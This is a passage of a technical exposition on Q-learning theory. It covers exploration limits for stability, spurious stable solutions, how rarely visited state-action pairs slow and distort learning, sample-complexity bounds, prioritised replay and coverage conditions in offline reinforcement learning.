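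To see why the policy helps, suppose that θ is so large that rewards hardly matter and that the learner is exactly ε-greedy. Greedy actions make up at least a fraction 1−ε of the visits to each state. The average squared value of the greedy estimates is therefore at most θᵀΣ_θθ/(1−ε). The next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, apart from the rewards,

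d‖θ‖²/dt ≤ −2(1 − γ/√(1−ε)) θᵀΣ_θθ.

The factor in brackets is positive if ε < 1−γ². This calculation explains why exploration must be small. Meyn's theorem for the tamed policy has the stricter limit

ε_γ = (1−γ)² / ((1−γ)² + γ²).

| γ | Meyn's limit ε_γ | 1−γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

But exploration must not be zero either. The inequality pulls the parameters back only if θᵀΣ_θθ is at least a fixed multiple of ‖θ‖². To ensure this, Meyn assumes that purely random actions, drawn from ν, would give the chain a unique stationary distribution μ_ν and a positive definite covariance matrix Σ_ν. Any route that takes N steps under purely random actions has at least ε^N times the same probability under b_θ. It follows that there is a constant δ > 0 with

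μ_θ(x,a) ≥ δμ_ν(x,a) and Σ_θ ≥ δΣ_ν for every θ.

The proof uses random exploration here. The assumption is weaker than requiring positive stationary probability for every state-action pair, because some states may be transient as long as data from the other states determine all the parameters.

The proof that the solution exists is similar to the proof for the rest point in the SARSA theorem. The average update is continuous and points inwards when θ is large, so a small step along it maps some large convex region into itself. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point θ*, where the update is zero. The projected Bellman equation at θ* uses the weights μ_θ*, which depend partly on θ* itself.

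For ε-greedy choice, Meyn proves a similar existence result, but the learner may have to break ties at random with particular probabilities. The chattering example has such a solution at θ = 0, where the estimates are tied and the average update is zero if the learner breaks the tie in favour of L about 69 per cent of the time.

Meyn also tested ε-greedy action selection on a version of Baird's counterexample with a reward of 10 in one of the seven states. With ε = 0.5, the parameters converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. Smaller values of ε restored stability at γ = 0.99. However, some eigenvalues of the linearised update approach zero as ε does, which can slow convergence.

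### Boundedness and its rates

Boundedness means only that the parameters stay within some distance of zero. Neither of Meyn's results shows that they converge to a solution, or that the solution is close to Q*. Mehta and Meyn prove that Q-learning with one parameter converges under the tamed policy to one of finitely many solutions, although different runs may reach different ones. Two parameters might cycle forever, and the behaviour of more than two could be more complicated.

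Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, add a rate to Meyn's boundedness result. They leave the Q-learning update unchanged, with no target network, regularisation or projection. They assume that the chain of states is irreducible and aperiodic under uniformly random actions, and use a tamed softmax with small ε and large κ. For step sizes proportional to (t+t₀)^(−ν), with ν between 1/2 and 1 and t₀ large enough, their bound has the form

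E[‖θ_t‖²] ≤ B₁ exp(−B₂(t+t₀)^(1−ν)) ‖θ₀‖² + B₃.

The first term shrinks quickly but B₃ does not shrink, so the rate describes how fast the effect of the starting parameters disappears, not how fast the estimates approach a solution. If ν = 1, the first term shrinks like a power of t instead.

The policy may change as fast as the parameters in this theorem. The proof requires the transition probabilities of the chain to differ between θ and θ′ by at most a multiple of

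‖θ − θ′‖ / (1 + ‖θ‖ + ‖θ′‖).

Large parameters must therefore move further than small ones to change the policy by the same amount, and taming ensures that they do. The chain must also remain irreducible and aperiodic under every limit of the policies as θ varies. This requirement excludes policies whose exploration is positive at each θ but disappears as θ grows. Taking random actions with a fixed probability ε meets this requirement.

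Liu and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning converges to Q* in the sense that the expected squared error tends to zero. An ordinary softmax mixed with random actions is enough as the behaviour policy, because the table entries stay bounded.

A bound on an average still allows individual runs to make rare but enormous excursions. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, rule these out. Let z_n measure the size of the parameters after n updates, and suppose that, on average, z_(n+1) is at most

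(1 − gαₙ)z_n + hαₙ

for some positive constants g and h. Without noise, z_n would approach the interval from 0 to h/g. With noise, the Robbins–Monro conditions alone do not ensure this. In their counterexample, z_n jumps by about n^(1/4) with probability about 1/n, so ever larger jumps keep occurring although the average stays under control.

In linear Q-learning, a single update can change z_n by at most a multiple of αₙ(z_n+1), so such jumps cannot occur. Liu and colleagues prove that z_n approaches a bounded interval with probability one, and they give a rate for individual runs and bounds on the probability of large deviations. All these results concern the distance to a bounded set, which they consider usually the best possible without strong assumptions about the problem.

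### Two stable solutions with ideal features

Q-learning can converge to a wrong limit even when the features can represent Q* exactly. Mehta and Meyn construct such an example, in which the parameters stay bounded but Q-learning has two stable solutions. The example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The learner minimises costs. One feature is Q* itself, and the other is the optimal Q-function for a second set of costs.

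| State, action | Actual cost | Second cost | First feature (Q*) | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

(The paper prints 3.56 instead of 6.56, but its costs and transition probabilities give 6.56.) The parameters (1,0) give Q*, whose greedy policy always takes action 1. They solve the projected Bellman equation under any behaviour policy, because the Bellman error of Q* is zero at every state-action pair.

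The parameters (0,1) give the second feature, whose greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. At these two pairs, the actual and second costs are equal, so the Bellman errors are zero there as well. The errors at the other two pairs are −3.47 and 1.51, but a nearly greedy learner rarely visits them. With the tamed Gibbs policy at κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, a second stable solution exists at (0.0076, 0.9942), close to (0,1).

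Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each, starting every run at (0.5, 0.6) so that about half would approach each solution. Near the wrong solution, if the random actions are uniform, the two rare state-action pairs together make up about one step in 2,000, or 2.5 steps per run. More data would not remove this solution, because it is a stable rest point of the mean ODE. The two common pairs determine both parameters almost completely, and the rare pairs have too little weight to change them much.

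The wrong solution's greedy policy has a discounted cost of 6.56 from state 0, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy. But the estimates at the two common pairs are almost exactly right for the policy the learner is following. The main mistake is the estimate of about 8.5 for action 1 in state 0, which makes the better action look worse.

If the learner acts completely at random (ε = 1), the errors at all four pairs affect the estimates. In this example, the mean ODE then converges to the correct parameters (1,0) from every starting point. This value of ε is far above Meyn's limit of 0.1 for γ = 0.75, while the value that produced two solutions is well below it. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why random behaviour succeeds here, and they still advise against fixed behaviour policies in most cases. They suggest running Q-learning several times, estimating the cost of each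 resulting policy, and keeping the best.

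## Pairs visited rarely: slow, noisy and lightly weighted estimates

Near the wrong solution in Mehta and Meyn's example, the pairs that could have revealed the error occurred about once in 2,000 steps. Positivity still held, because it only requires each pair's frequency to be above zero. But a low frequency slows learning at a pair and makes its estimate noisy, since the estimate rests on few observations. If pairs share parameters, a rare pair also gets little weight in the fit. More data makes up for the slow learning and the noise, but not for the low weight.

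### How slowly a rare pair learns

In tabular Q-learning, the mean ODE moves the entry for (x,a) at a rate proportional to μ(x,a). A pair with frequency 0.0001 gets about 100 updates in a million steps, and the step size determines how much those updates reduce the error. Suppose that γ = 0 and the initial error is 1.

| Step size | Average error after a million steps |
|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.00005 |
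| Constant, 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1/(1+N) at the pair's N-th visit | 0.01 |
| 1/t, shared by all pairs | 0.9986 |

The shared step size 1/t meets the Robbins–Monro conditions, so under positivity the estimate converges to the correct value. But the average error after T steps is about T^(−0.0001), so halving it takes about 2^10,000 steps. With bootstrapping, the mean ODE guarantees only a decay exponent of μ_min(1−γ), which is even smaller.

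Chen and colleagues found the same sensitivity with linear features in their paper on nonlinear stochastic approximation. Let c₀ measure how strongly the mean ODE pulls the parameters towards the solution. With step sizes c/(k+h), the squared error falls roughly like 1/k if c exceeds 1/c₀. For smaller c, their bound falls only like k^(−c₀c), apart from a logarithmic factor. In a table with γ = 0, c₀ equals μ_min, so if the rarest pair has frequency 0.0001, c must exceed 10,000. Step sizes that shrink like k^(−ν), with ν below 1, don't require knowing c₀, but the squared error then falls only like k^(−ν).

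### How many samples the table needs

Sample-size bounds give a trajectory length that is enough to bring every entry within ε of Q* with high probability. Besides μ_min, they involve the chain's cover time and mixing time. The cover time t_cover is the number of steps within which the learner has probability at least 1/2 of visiting every pair. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current pair is within 1/4 of μ in total variation, whatever the starting pair.

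A chain can mix fast and still visit some pairs rarely. In the two-state example with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, t_mix is only 3, because a learner in B soon leaves and a learner in A is already in the state where the chain spends 98 per cent of its time. Yet three of the four pairs each have frequency 1/102, and the cover time is about 140 steps.

Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour gave early bounds in terms of the cover time in 2003. Carolyn Beck and R. Srikant gave a bound for constant step sizes in 2012, and Guannan Qu and Adam Wierman gave one in terms of μ_min and the mixing time in 2020. Li, Wei and colleagues then reduced the dependence on μ_min from 1/μ_min² to 1/μ_min in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), and Li, Cai and colleagues removed a factor of 1/(1−γ) in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021).

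The last column below evaluates each formula for the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. All the formulas omit constants and logarithms, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Result | Steps needed | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, linearly decaying steps | t_cover^(1/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | over 10²⁵ |
| 2012, constant steps, n pairs | t_cover³ n / ((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹² |
| 2020, Qu and Wierman | t_mix / (μ_min²(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 3 billion |
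| 2020, constant steps | 1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)) | 10 million |
| 2021, constant steps | 1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)) | 1 million |

In the two newest bounds, the mixing time appears only in a term that does not grow as ε shrinks, which is about 3,000 steps in the example. Chen and colleagues explain this in their 2026 monograph by dividing the trajectory into windows of length about t_mix/μ_min, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, each window contains at least about t_mix visits to every pair. Each window therefore yields at least as much progress as t_mix rounds of a simpler algorithm that uses a simulator to update every pair once per round. That algorithm needs about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds, and dividing by μ_min converts rounds into steps.

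The same argument works for chains that do not mix, including those that cycle forever, if each window is as long as the cover time. The theorem's constant step size is proportional to 1/((1−γ)Tμ_min), up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues note that a step size computed from the data can replace it without worsening the bound, so μ_min need not be known in advance.

The factor 1/μ_min is unavoidable for any method that must be accurate at every pair. In T steps, the rarest pair is visited about μ_min T times. If the outcomes there have standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of about σ/√(μ_min T), so an error of ε requires about σ²/(μ_min ε²) steps. Even if outcomes are deterministic, so that one visit is enough, it takes about 1/μ_min steps to get that visit. Changing the update rule can't add observations to the trajectory, though a different behaviour policy can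 raise μ_min.

The fourth power of 1/(1−γ), by contrast, comes from Q-learning itself. Chen and colleagues report a lower bound for Q-learning that matches the leading term of the 2021 result. The cause is overestimation. In the 2021 paper's hard example, one state has two identical actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and usually keeps the learner in that state. At γ = 0.9, both actions have a value of 7.5. The larger of two noisy estimates is too high on average, and bootstrapping feeds that excess back into both. The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues includes a variance-reduced Q-learning that lowers the power to three, but its bound still contains 1/μ_min.

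### How noise spreads from rare pairs

A central limit theorem describes the size of the remaining error as well as its rate. Let Q̄_n be the average of the first n tables that Q-learning produces, a device called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. Under suitable conditions, √n(Q̄_n − Q*) approaches a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and some covariance matrix V. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning*, gives the formula

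V = H⁻¹SH⁻ᵀ, with H = D(I − γP*).

D is again the diagonal matrix of frequencies, and P* is the transition matrix from each pair to the next state and the optimal action there. S is diagonal with entries μ(x,a)σ²(x,a), where σ²(x,a) is the variance of the Q-learning target at (x,a) when the table equals Q*. Liu's rewards are deterministic, so this variance comes from random transitions. Independent reward noise would add to it.

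The frequencies enter through D⁻¹ twice and through S once, which leaves one factor of 1/μ. Let M(z,w) be the expected discounted number of visits to pair w by a learner that starts at pair z and then acts optimally. Since M = (I − γP*)⁻¹, the variance at z is

V(z,z) = Σ_w M(z,w)² σ²(w)/μ(w).

A rare pair therefore makes its own estimate noisy, and also the estimate of every pair from which the optimal policy leads to it. To see this in the two-state example, add independent noise with standard deviation 1 to every reward. The formula gives these standard deviations for the averaged estimates after a million steps:

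| Pair | Frequency | Standard deviation | If all frequencies were 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,stay) | 0.971 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| (A,move) | 0.0098 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| (B,stay) | 0.0098 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| (B,move) | 0.0098 | 0.083 | 0.016 |

The pair (A,stay) supplies 97 per cent of the data, but its value estimate is almost as noisy as those of the other pairs because most of its value comes from later rewards at (B,stay). If γ were 0, the standard deviation of the estimate would be only 0.001.

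Without averaging, a poor choice of step size can make the estimates much noisier. *Fastest Convergence for Q-Learning* (Devraj and Meyn, 2017) analyzes linear updates with step size g/n. The scaled covariance of the latest estimate is finite if every eigenvalue of g times the mean-update matrix has a real part below −1/2. It is infinite if some eigenvalue has a real part of −1/2 or greater and there is noise in the corresponding direction.

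Near Q*, if optimal actions are unique, Q-learning behaves like such a linear update with matrix −H. The frequencies sum to 1, so the diagonal entries of H sum to at most 1. With two or more pairs, H must then have an eigenvalue with real part at most 1/2, so g = 1 is too small. In the two-state example, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/1020, so g must exceed 510.

Devraj and Meyn's algorithm, Zap Q-learning, replaces g with a matrix that approximates the inverse of the mean-update matrix. This cancels D in the average motion, so the estimates for rare pairs no longer lag behind. They show that, for linear updates, no gain matrix can achieve a smaller covariance than H⁻¹SH⁻ᵀ. The factor 1/μ in the noise remains even with a better gain.

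### How soon the Gaussian description applies

Confidence intervals based on the limiting distribution are reliable only when n is large enough. Liu measures the gap from the limit in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. With step sizes proportional to (t+b)^(−3/4), the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. In an example with two states and one action, no other exponent between 1/2 and 1 gives a faster rate. The rate is slow there because successive samples depend on each other, which produces an average error proportional to the step size. Neither state is rare, since their frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4. If a simulator supplies independent samples for every pair in every round, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of rounds.

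Rubtsov, Samsonov and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning*, compare the probabilities that the two distributions assign to boxes, which are sets with one interval for each pair. Simultaneous confidence intervals require this comparison. The difference between the probabilities shrinks like n^(−1/6), again up to logarithms, and depends only logarithmically on the number of pairs, apart from problem-dependent constants.

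Those constants may hide a strong dependence on μ_min, and Liu lists the best dependence as an open question. One effect is visible in Liu's conditions on the step sizes. If the initial step size is α₀, the offset b must be at least

3/(α₀μ_min(1−γ)).

For α₀ = 0.1 in the two-state example, this is 30,600 steps, during which the step size falls by only about 40 per cent.

Rubtsov and colleagues also bound the error of the latest table after t steps. For step sizes that shrink like t^(−ω), the bound is proportional to

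t_mix / ((1−γ)^(5/2) μ_min^(3/2) t^(ω/2)).

Making μ_min a hundred times smaller multiplies this bound by 1,000. At ω = 2/3, restoring the old value then takes a billion times as many steps. The paper compares this bound with an earlier one for step sizes that eventually shrink like 1/t. The earlier bound grows only like 1/√μ_min, and restoring its old value would take a hundred times as many steps. The difference comes from a finer analysis and is probably weak evidence about how the algorithms compare.

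Neither Gaussian result covers every problem that satisfies positivity. Rubtsov and colleagues require a unique optimal policy, and Liu's conditions also exclude ties between optimal actions. Liu also requires noise at every pair, so transitions and rewards cannot both be deterministic at any pair.

### What a constant step size leaves behind

With a constant step size, a rare pair is slower than a common one but not necessarily noisier. Suppose again that γ = 0 and that the rewards at a pair have variance σ². After many visits, the variance of its estimate settles at

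ασ²/(2−α),

which does not contain μ. At α = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.23σ for every pair. The estimate depends mainly on the last few dozen visits, so a pair with frequency 0.5 gains nothing from the rest of its data. For a pair with frequency 0.0001, about 1/(αμ) = 100,000 steps must pass before the weight of an old estimate falls to about a third.

General bounds are far more pessimistic. Lee bounds the worst expected error that remains with n pairs by

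9 μ_max n √α / (μ_min^(3/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)),

where μ_max is the largest frequency and the learner draws pairs independently from μ. In the two-state example this is about 11 million times √α. Bringing it below 1 would take a step size of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, although no estimate can be wrong by more than about 10 in the first place.

Averaging the tables reduces the fluctuations but not the bias that a constant step size causes when γ is positive. When optimal actions are unique, one can cancel the bias terms proportional to α by doubling the average from a run with step size α and subtracting the average from a run with step size 2α. Ties between optimal actions can cause a larger bias, which this combination does not cancel. Zhang and Xie propose an extrapolation scheme that cancels the leading bias in both cases, without requiring the user to know whether ties exist.

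### Low weight in a shared fit

Suppose that two pairs share one parameter θ, which is the estimate for both. Let γ = 0, let the true values be 0 and 10, and let the frequencies be 0.99 and 0.01. The mean ODE settles at

θ = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

The common pair has an error of 0.1 and the rare pair an error of 9.9. A longer trajectory only brings the shared estimate closer to 0.1. In a table, the same visit frequencies would slow learning for the rare pair, but its entry would still converge to 10.

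By the learner's own measure, the fit is good. Define the μ-weighted norm of a function f of state-action pairs as

‖f‖_μ = √(E_μ[f²]).

The error in this norm is √(0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 9.9²), or about 0.995. In general, a single pair contributes μ(x,a)f(x,a)² to the average, so a total error e in the norm allows an error at that pair of up to

e/√μ(x,a).

Here the limit is 9.95, and the rare pair nearly reaches it. At frequency 0.0001, the error at the pair can be 10 when the overall error is 0.1.

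The best-known guarantee for linear features uses this norm. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved it for learning the Q-function Q^b of the behaviour policy. If θ* is the parameter vector to which the algorithm converges, then

‖Q_θ* − Q^b‖_μ ≤ ‖ΠQ^b − Q^b‖_μ / (1−γ).

The numerator on the right is the smallest error any choice of parameters could achieve. To prove the bound, we split the error on the left into the distance from Q_θ* to ΠQ^b and the distance from ΠQ^b to Q^b. The Bellman operator of b multiplies μ-weighted distances by at most γ, and Π does not increase them, so the distance from Q_θ* to ΠQ^b is at most γ times the whole error. Rearranging gives the result. The two parts are also orthogonal in this norm, so Pythagoras' theorem improves the factor to 1/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9.

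For Q-learning, a similar argument works when γ² < b_min, and the same split bounds the distance to Q* by the best possible error divided by 1 − γ/√b_min. With two equally likely actions and γ = 0.5, the bound is about 3.4 times the best possible error. With the same two actions, the argument gives no bound once γ reaches about 0.71.

None of these results guarantees an accurate estimate for an individual rare pair. This affects action choice, because the greedy policy compares actions within a state, and the behaviour policy may have tried one of them a thousand times as often as another. The estimate for the rarer action can be badly wrong with little effect on the weighted error.

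### When sharing helps a rare pair

Sharing a parameter replaces the noise of a few observations with a bias, which can be a good exchange. Suppose that a rare pair has frequency μ, a much more common pair has a true value that differs from the rare one's by Δ, and rewards have standard deviation σ. After n steps, the rare pair's own average has a standard error of about σ/√(μn). A shared parameter has much less noise but is wrong by about Δ at the rare pair. Sharing is therefore better roughly while

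Δ < σ/√(μn).

| Steps, for μ = 0.0001 and σ = 1 | Visits to the rare pair | Largest gap Δ for which sharing helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |

So sharing can help early in training and hurt later.

A wide network can do both without a permanent error. Take two pairs with frequencies 0.99 and 0.01, and let γ = 0 and the kernel be 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. If both estimates start at 0 and both true values are 10, updates at the common pair raise the rare pair's estimate to about 9 long before its own data could.

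If the true values are 0 and 10 instead, each correction at the rare pair also raises the common pair's estimate, and updates at the common pair undo most of the change. The rare pair's error shrinks at a rate of 0.0019, compared with 0.01 with tabular Q-learning. Positivity ensures that both estimates are eventually correct, but much of the error remains if training stops early.

### Reweighting and replaying rare data

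Multiplying each update by a weight proportional to 1/μ(x,a) makes every pair count equally. In the example with true values 0 and 10, this moves θ from 0.1 to 5, which reduces the worst error from 9.9 to 5 but raises the common pair's error from 0.1 to 5. Reweighting therefore only changes the compromise between the two pairs. Giving the rare pair its own parameter would remove the conflict.

Equal weighting also amplifies noise. After 10,000 steps, including 100 visits to the rare pair, an equally weighted fit has a standard deviation of 0.05σ, compared with 0.01σ for the ordinary fit.

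With bootstrapping, reweighting can even cause divergence. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, where the estimates are θ and 2θ, suppose state 1 makes up one per cent of the data. At γ = 0.9 the average update is −0.39θ, so θ converges to the correct value of zero. If the two states are instead weighted equally, θ diverges, as it would if each state made up half the data.

In deep Q-learning, the usual way to emphasise some data is to change how often the learner replays it from memory. Tom Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced prioritised experience replay, which they published in 2016. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each stored transition i has a priority pᵢ, equal to the absolute value of its temporal difference plus a small constant. The learner replays it with probability

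P(i) = pᵢ^ω / Σⱼ pⱼ^ω.

At ω = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and a larger ω favours surprising ones more strongly. Since this changes the data distribution, the method also multiplies each update by an importance weight,

(1/(N P(i)))^ν,

where N is the number of stored transitions. The exponent ν usually rises to 1 during training.

In the two-pair example, suppose the memory holds the pairs in proportions 0.99 and 0.01, with ω = 1, and ignore the small constant. Without importance weights, the parameter settles where 0.99θ² = 0.01(10−θ)², which gives θ = 0.91 instead of 0.1. With ν = 1, the weights exactly cancel the uneven sampling, and θ returns to 0.1. Fully corrected prioritisation can therefore speed up learning about rare pairs, but it does not give them more weight in the final fit.

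Another drawback of uncorrected prioritisation is that a large temporal difference can come from luck. Suppose a single pair gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its true value is 0.1, but by the same equation the estimate settles at 0.91, about nine times as high. A large temporal difference raises the priority whether it comes from a rare pair or from a rare outcome at a common one. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) bases the priorities on uncertainty instead, and warns that uneven sampling biases the value estimates.

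In the original experiments, Schaul and colleagues added prioritised replay to DeepMind's Atari system and compared it with uniform replay on 49 games. Scores improved on 41 of them, and the median score rose from 48 to 106 per cent of the human reference level. These results do not show that the gain came from rarely visited state-action pairs, since large errors also occur at common ones.

Recent evidence on this point is more limited. In a small test, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found that a deep Q-network without replay earned about half as much reward in late episodes as one with prioritised replay. Because prioritised replay both adds a memory and changes how the learner samples from it, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emphasising rare data.

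*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) addresses rarity more directly. In its simulated traffic, the cost that measures risk is close to zero at most steps and occasionally spikes, so uniform replay seldom shows the learner a dangerous moment. The method learns from rewards and risk costs together, and gives each transition the priority

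ω_r|δ_r| + ω_c|δ_c|,

where δ_r and δ_c are the temporal differences for reward and cost, and ω_r and ω_c are their weights. A transition with an ordinary reward but an unexpected risk can then return to training often.

Replaying 100 visits to a pair adds no new observations. Replay can bring the estimate close to the average of the 100 observed outcomes, but if outcomes have standard deviation σ, that average still has a standard error of σ/10.

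## Pairs never visited: learning from fixed data

In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the learner works from a fixed set of data and cannot collect more. For example, a hospital may have years of records of its doctors' treatments, but it cannot let an algorithm try treatments at random to fill the gaps. Here μ(x,a) is the share of the records that fall on the state-action pair (x,a). It is usually zero for many pairs, such as those involving treatments that the doctors never used.

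### How the maximum picks out errors

In a table, an untried pair keeps its initial value. A network instead extrapolates from the pairs in the data, and Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They name two causes besides the most obvious one, missing pairs. A few records of a pair may misrepresent its transition probabilities, and training gives most weight to common pairs, which may not be the ones the learned policy visits.

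Extrapolated values can be too low as easily as too high, but the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select the ones that are too high. Suppose that in every state the data contain one action, and each of ten untried actions is worth 1 less than that action. The network estimates the gap between each untried action and the tried one with an independent error of mean zero and standard deviation 1. In 82 per cent of states, at least one untried action then has a higher estimate than the tried one. Averaged over all states, the maximum exceeds the estimate for the tried action by 0.59.

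Bootstrapping passes this excess back to the pairs in the data. If the estimates for untried actions rise along with those for tried ones, as they can in a network, bootstrapping adds the excess again at every step. With γ = 0.9, the estimates for the tried actions settle about 0.9 × 0.59/(1 − 0.9) = 5.3 too high. A greedy policy would take untried actions in most states and lose 1 each time.

### Two experiments

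Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous actions. They used DDPG, a method related to deep Q-learning in which a second network searches for the action with the highest estimated value. In each test, one agent collected data and another learned from that data without acting.

| Dataset | How the first agent collected it | What happened to the second agent |
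|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps of training, with strong random noise (0.5) added to its actions | Performed much worse than the first agent, with unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | A million steps with weaker noise (0.1), while both agents trained on the same records | Performed worse in every trial, with diverging estimates, while the first agent's stayed stable |
| Imitation | A million transitions from a fully trained agent | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn |

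The concurrent test is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than both an ordinary deep Q-network and the policy that had collected the data.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the concurrent design to look for the cause. They trained an active and a passive deep Q-network on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million steps. The two networks started from different random weights and trained on identical batches in the same order, but only the active one chose actions. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two greedy policies differed in more than 75 per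 cent of states on average. Yet the passive network strongly and increasingly overestimated values in only about 12 of the games.

When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's targets, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. They then copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original continued to generate. The copy started with the same good policy, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with SARSA, or with plain regression on observed returns, which involves no bootstrapping. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

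The active learner was ε-greedy, so its data occasionally included other actions. A fit that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about rare actions, and the greedy policy chooses the wrong action if these errors make just one of them look best. The policy may then reach states with even less data. An active learner would collect data there and correct the mistake.

Several changes to the data supported this explanation. The passive learner performed more like the active one when the latter acted more randomly. Replacing 10 to 20 per cent of the passive learner's data with its own experience reduced the gap substantially, and replacing half removed it. A larger replay memory mostly delayed the failure. On small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. When the passive learner trained only the final linear layer and shared the other layers with the active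 network, it performed as well as the active learner.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless it has strong regularisation or other built-in constraints. Their learners had neither, so their experiments provide little evidence about methods designed for fixed data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, still describes overestimated values at poorly covered pairs as a central difficulty, but one that such methods can control under suitable conditions. Theoretical work in 2026 focuses on finding the weakest such conditions.

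### Covering every policy or one good policy

The older substitute for positivity goes back to Rémi Munos in 2003. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, state it as the existence of a constant C such that, for every policy and every time step, the probability of being at (x,a) is at most Cμ(x,a). This amounts to positivity on every pair that some policy can reach, with a limit on how rare those pairs can be in the data.

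Under this condition, Chen and Jiang analyse fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to the targets r + γ max_u Q(y,u) computed from the previous fit. The function comes from a finite set F, which must be complete, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in F is also in F. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm finds a policy whose return is within a fraction ε of the maximum possible return from the best one, if the number of records is of order

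C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the bound is still large. For C = 100, a million functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it is about 1.7 billion records, ignoring constants. Completeness is also hard to ensure, because adding a function to F can break completeness if F lacks that function's Bellman update.

Some environments make C huge whatever the data. One example is a tree with K actions at each node and depth H, in which every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. At least one leaf makes up at most 1/K^H of the data, and some policy always reaches it, so C is at least K^H. With four actions and a depth of 20, that is about 10¹². Chen and Jiang prove that every algorithm needs an exponential number of samples here, even if it chooses its own data distribution. But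 C can be moderate in problems with millions of possible images if a small number of hidden states generates them.

Covering every policy also means covering bad ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between a good arm and a bad one. If the good arm makes up 99.99 per cent of the records, C must be 10,000 to cover the policy that always takes the bad arm, but only 1.0001 to cover the policy that always takes the good one.

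Single-policy coverage therefore bounds the coverage ratio C* of just one policy, usually an optimal one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of samples needed for a table with S states is then proportional to SC*/ε², times a power of the horizon. Even when C* is infinite, a learner can sometimes improve on the policy that collected the data, so the survey goes too far in saying that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement. For example, if the data contain actions with rewards 1 and 2 but omit one with reward 3, C* is infinite, but a learner can still choose the action with reward 2 and get more than the average reward in the data.

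### Why good coverage of features is not enough

With linear features, a feature covariance matrix Σ that is well away from singular is not an adequate substitute for positivity, although it is enough for accurate predictions in ordinary regression. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the features represent the Q-function of every policy exactly, and that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d at every time step, the largest value possible for d-dimensional feature vectors of norm at most 1. They prove that estimating the value of a policy to within a constant error can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps.

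The example has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The first action always leads to the next special state, and the second takes each ordinary state to its counterpart at the next step. The data include no special states and cover both actions equally in all the ordinary states, which gives Σ = I/d, where I is the identity matrix.

In each ordinary state, the first action's feature vector has a single 1, in a position of its own. The special state's feature vector for this action is the sum of those m vectors divided by √m. If the ordinary states' values for this action are all v, the special state's value is therefore √m·v. Any error these estimates share also grows by a factor of √m. Because the first action leads to the next special state, the enlarged error becomes part of the target one step earlier, where it grows by a factor of √m again.

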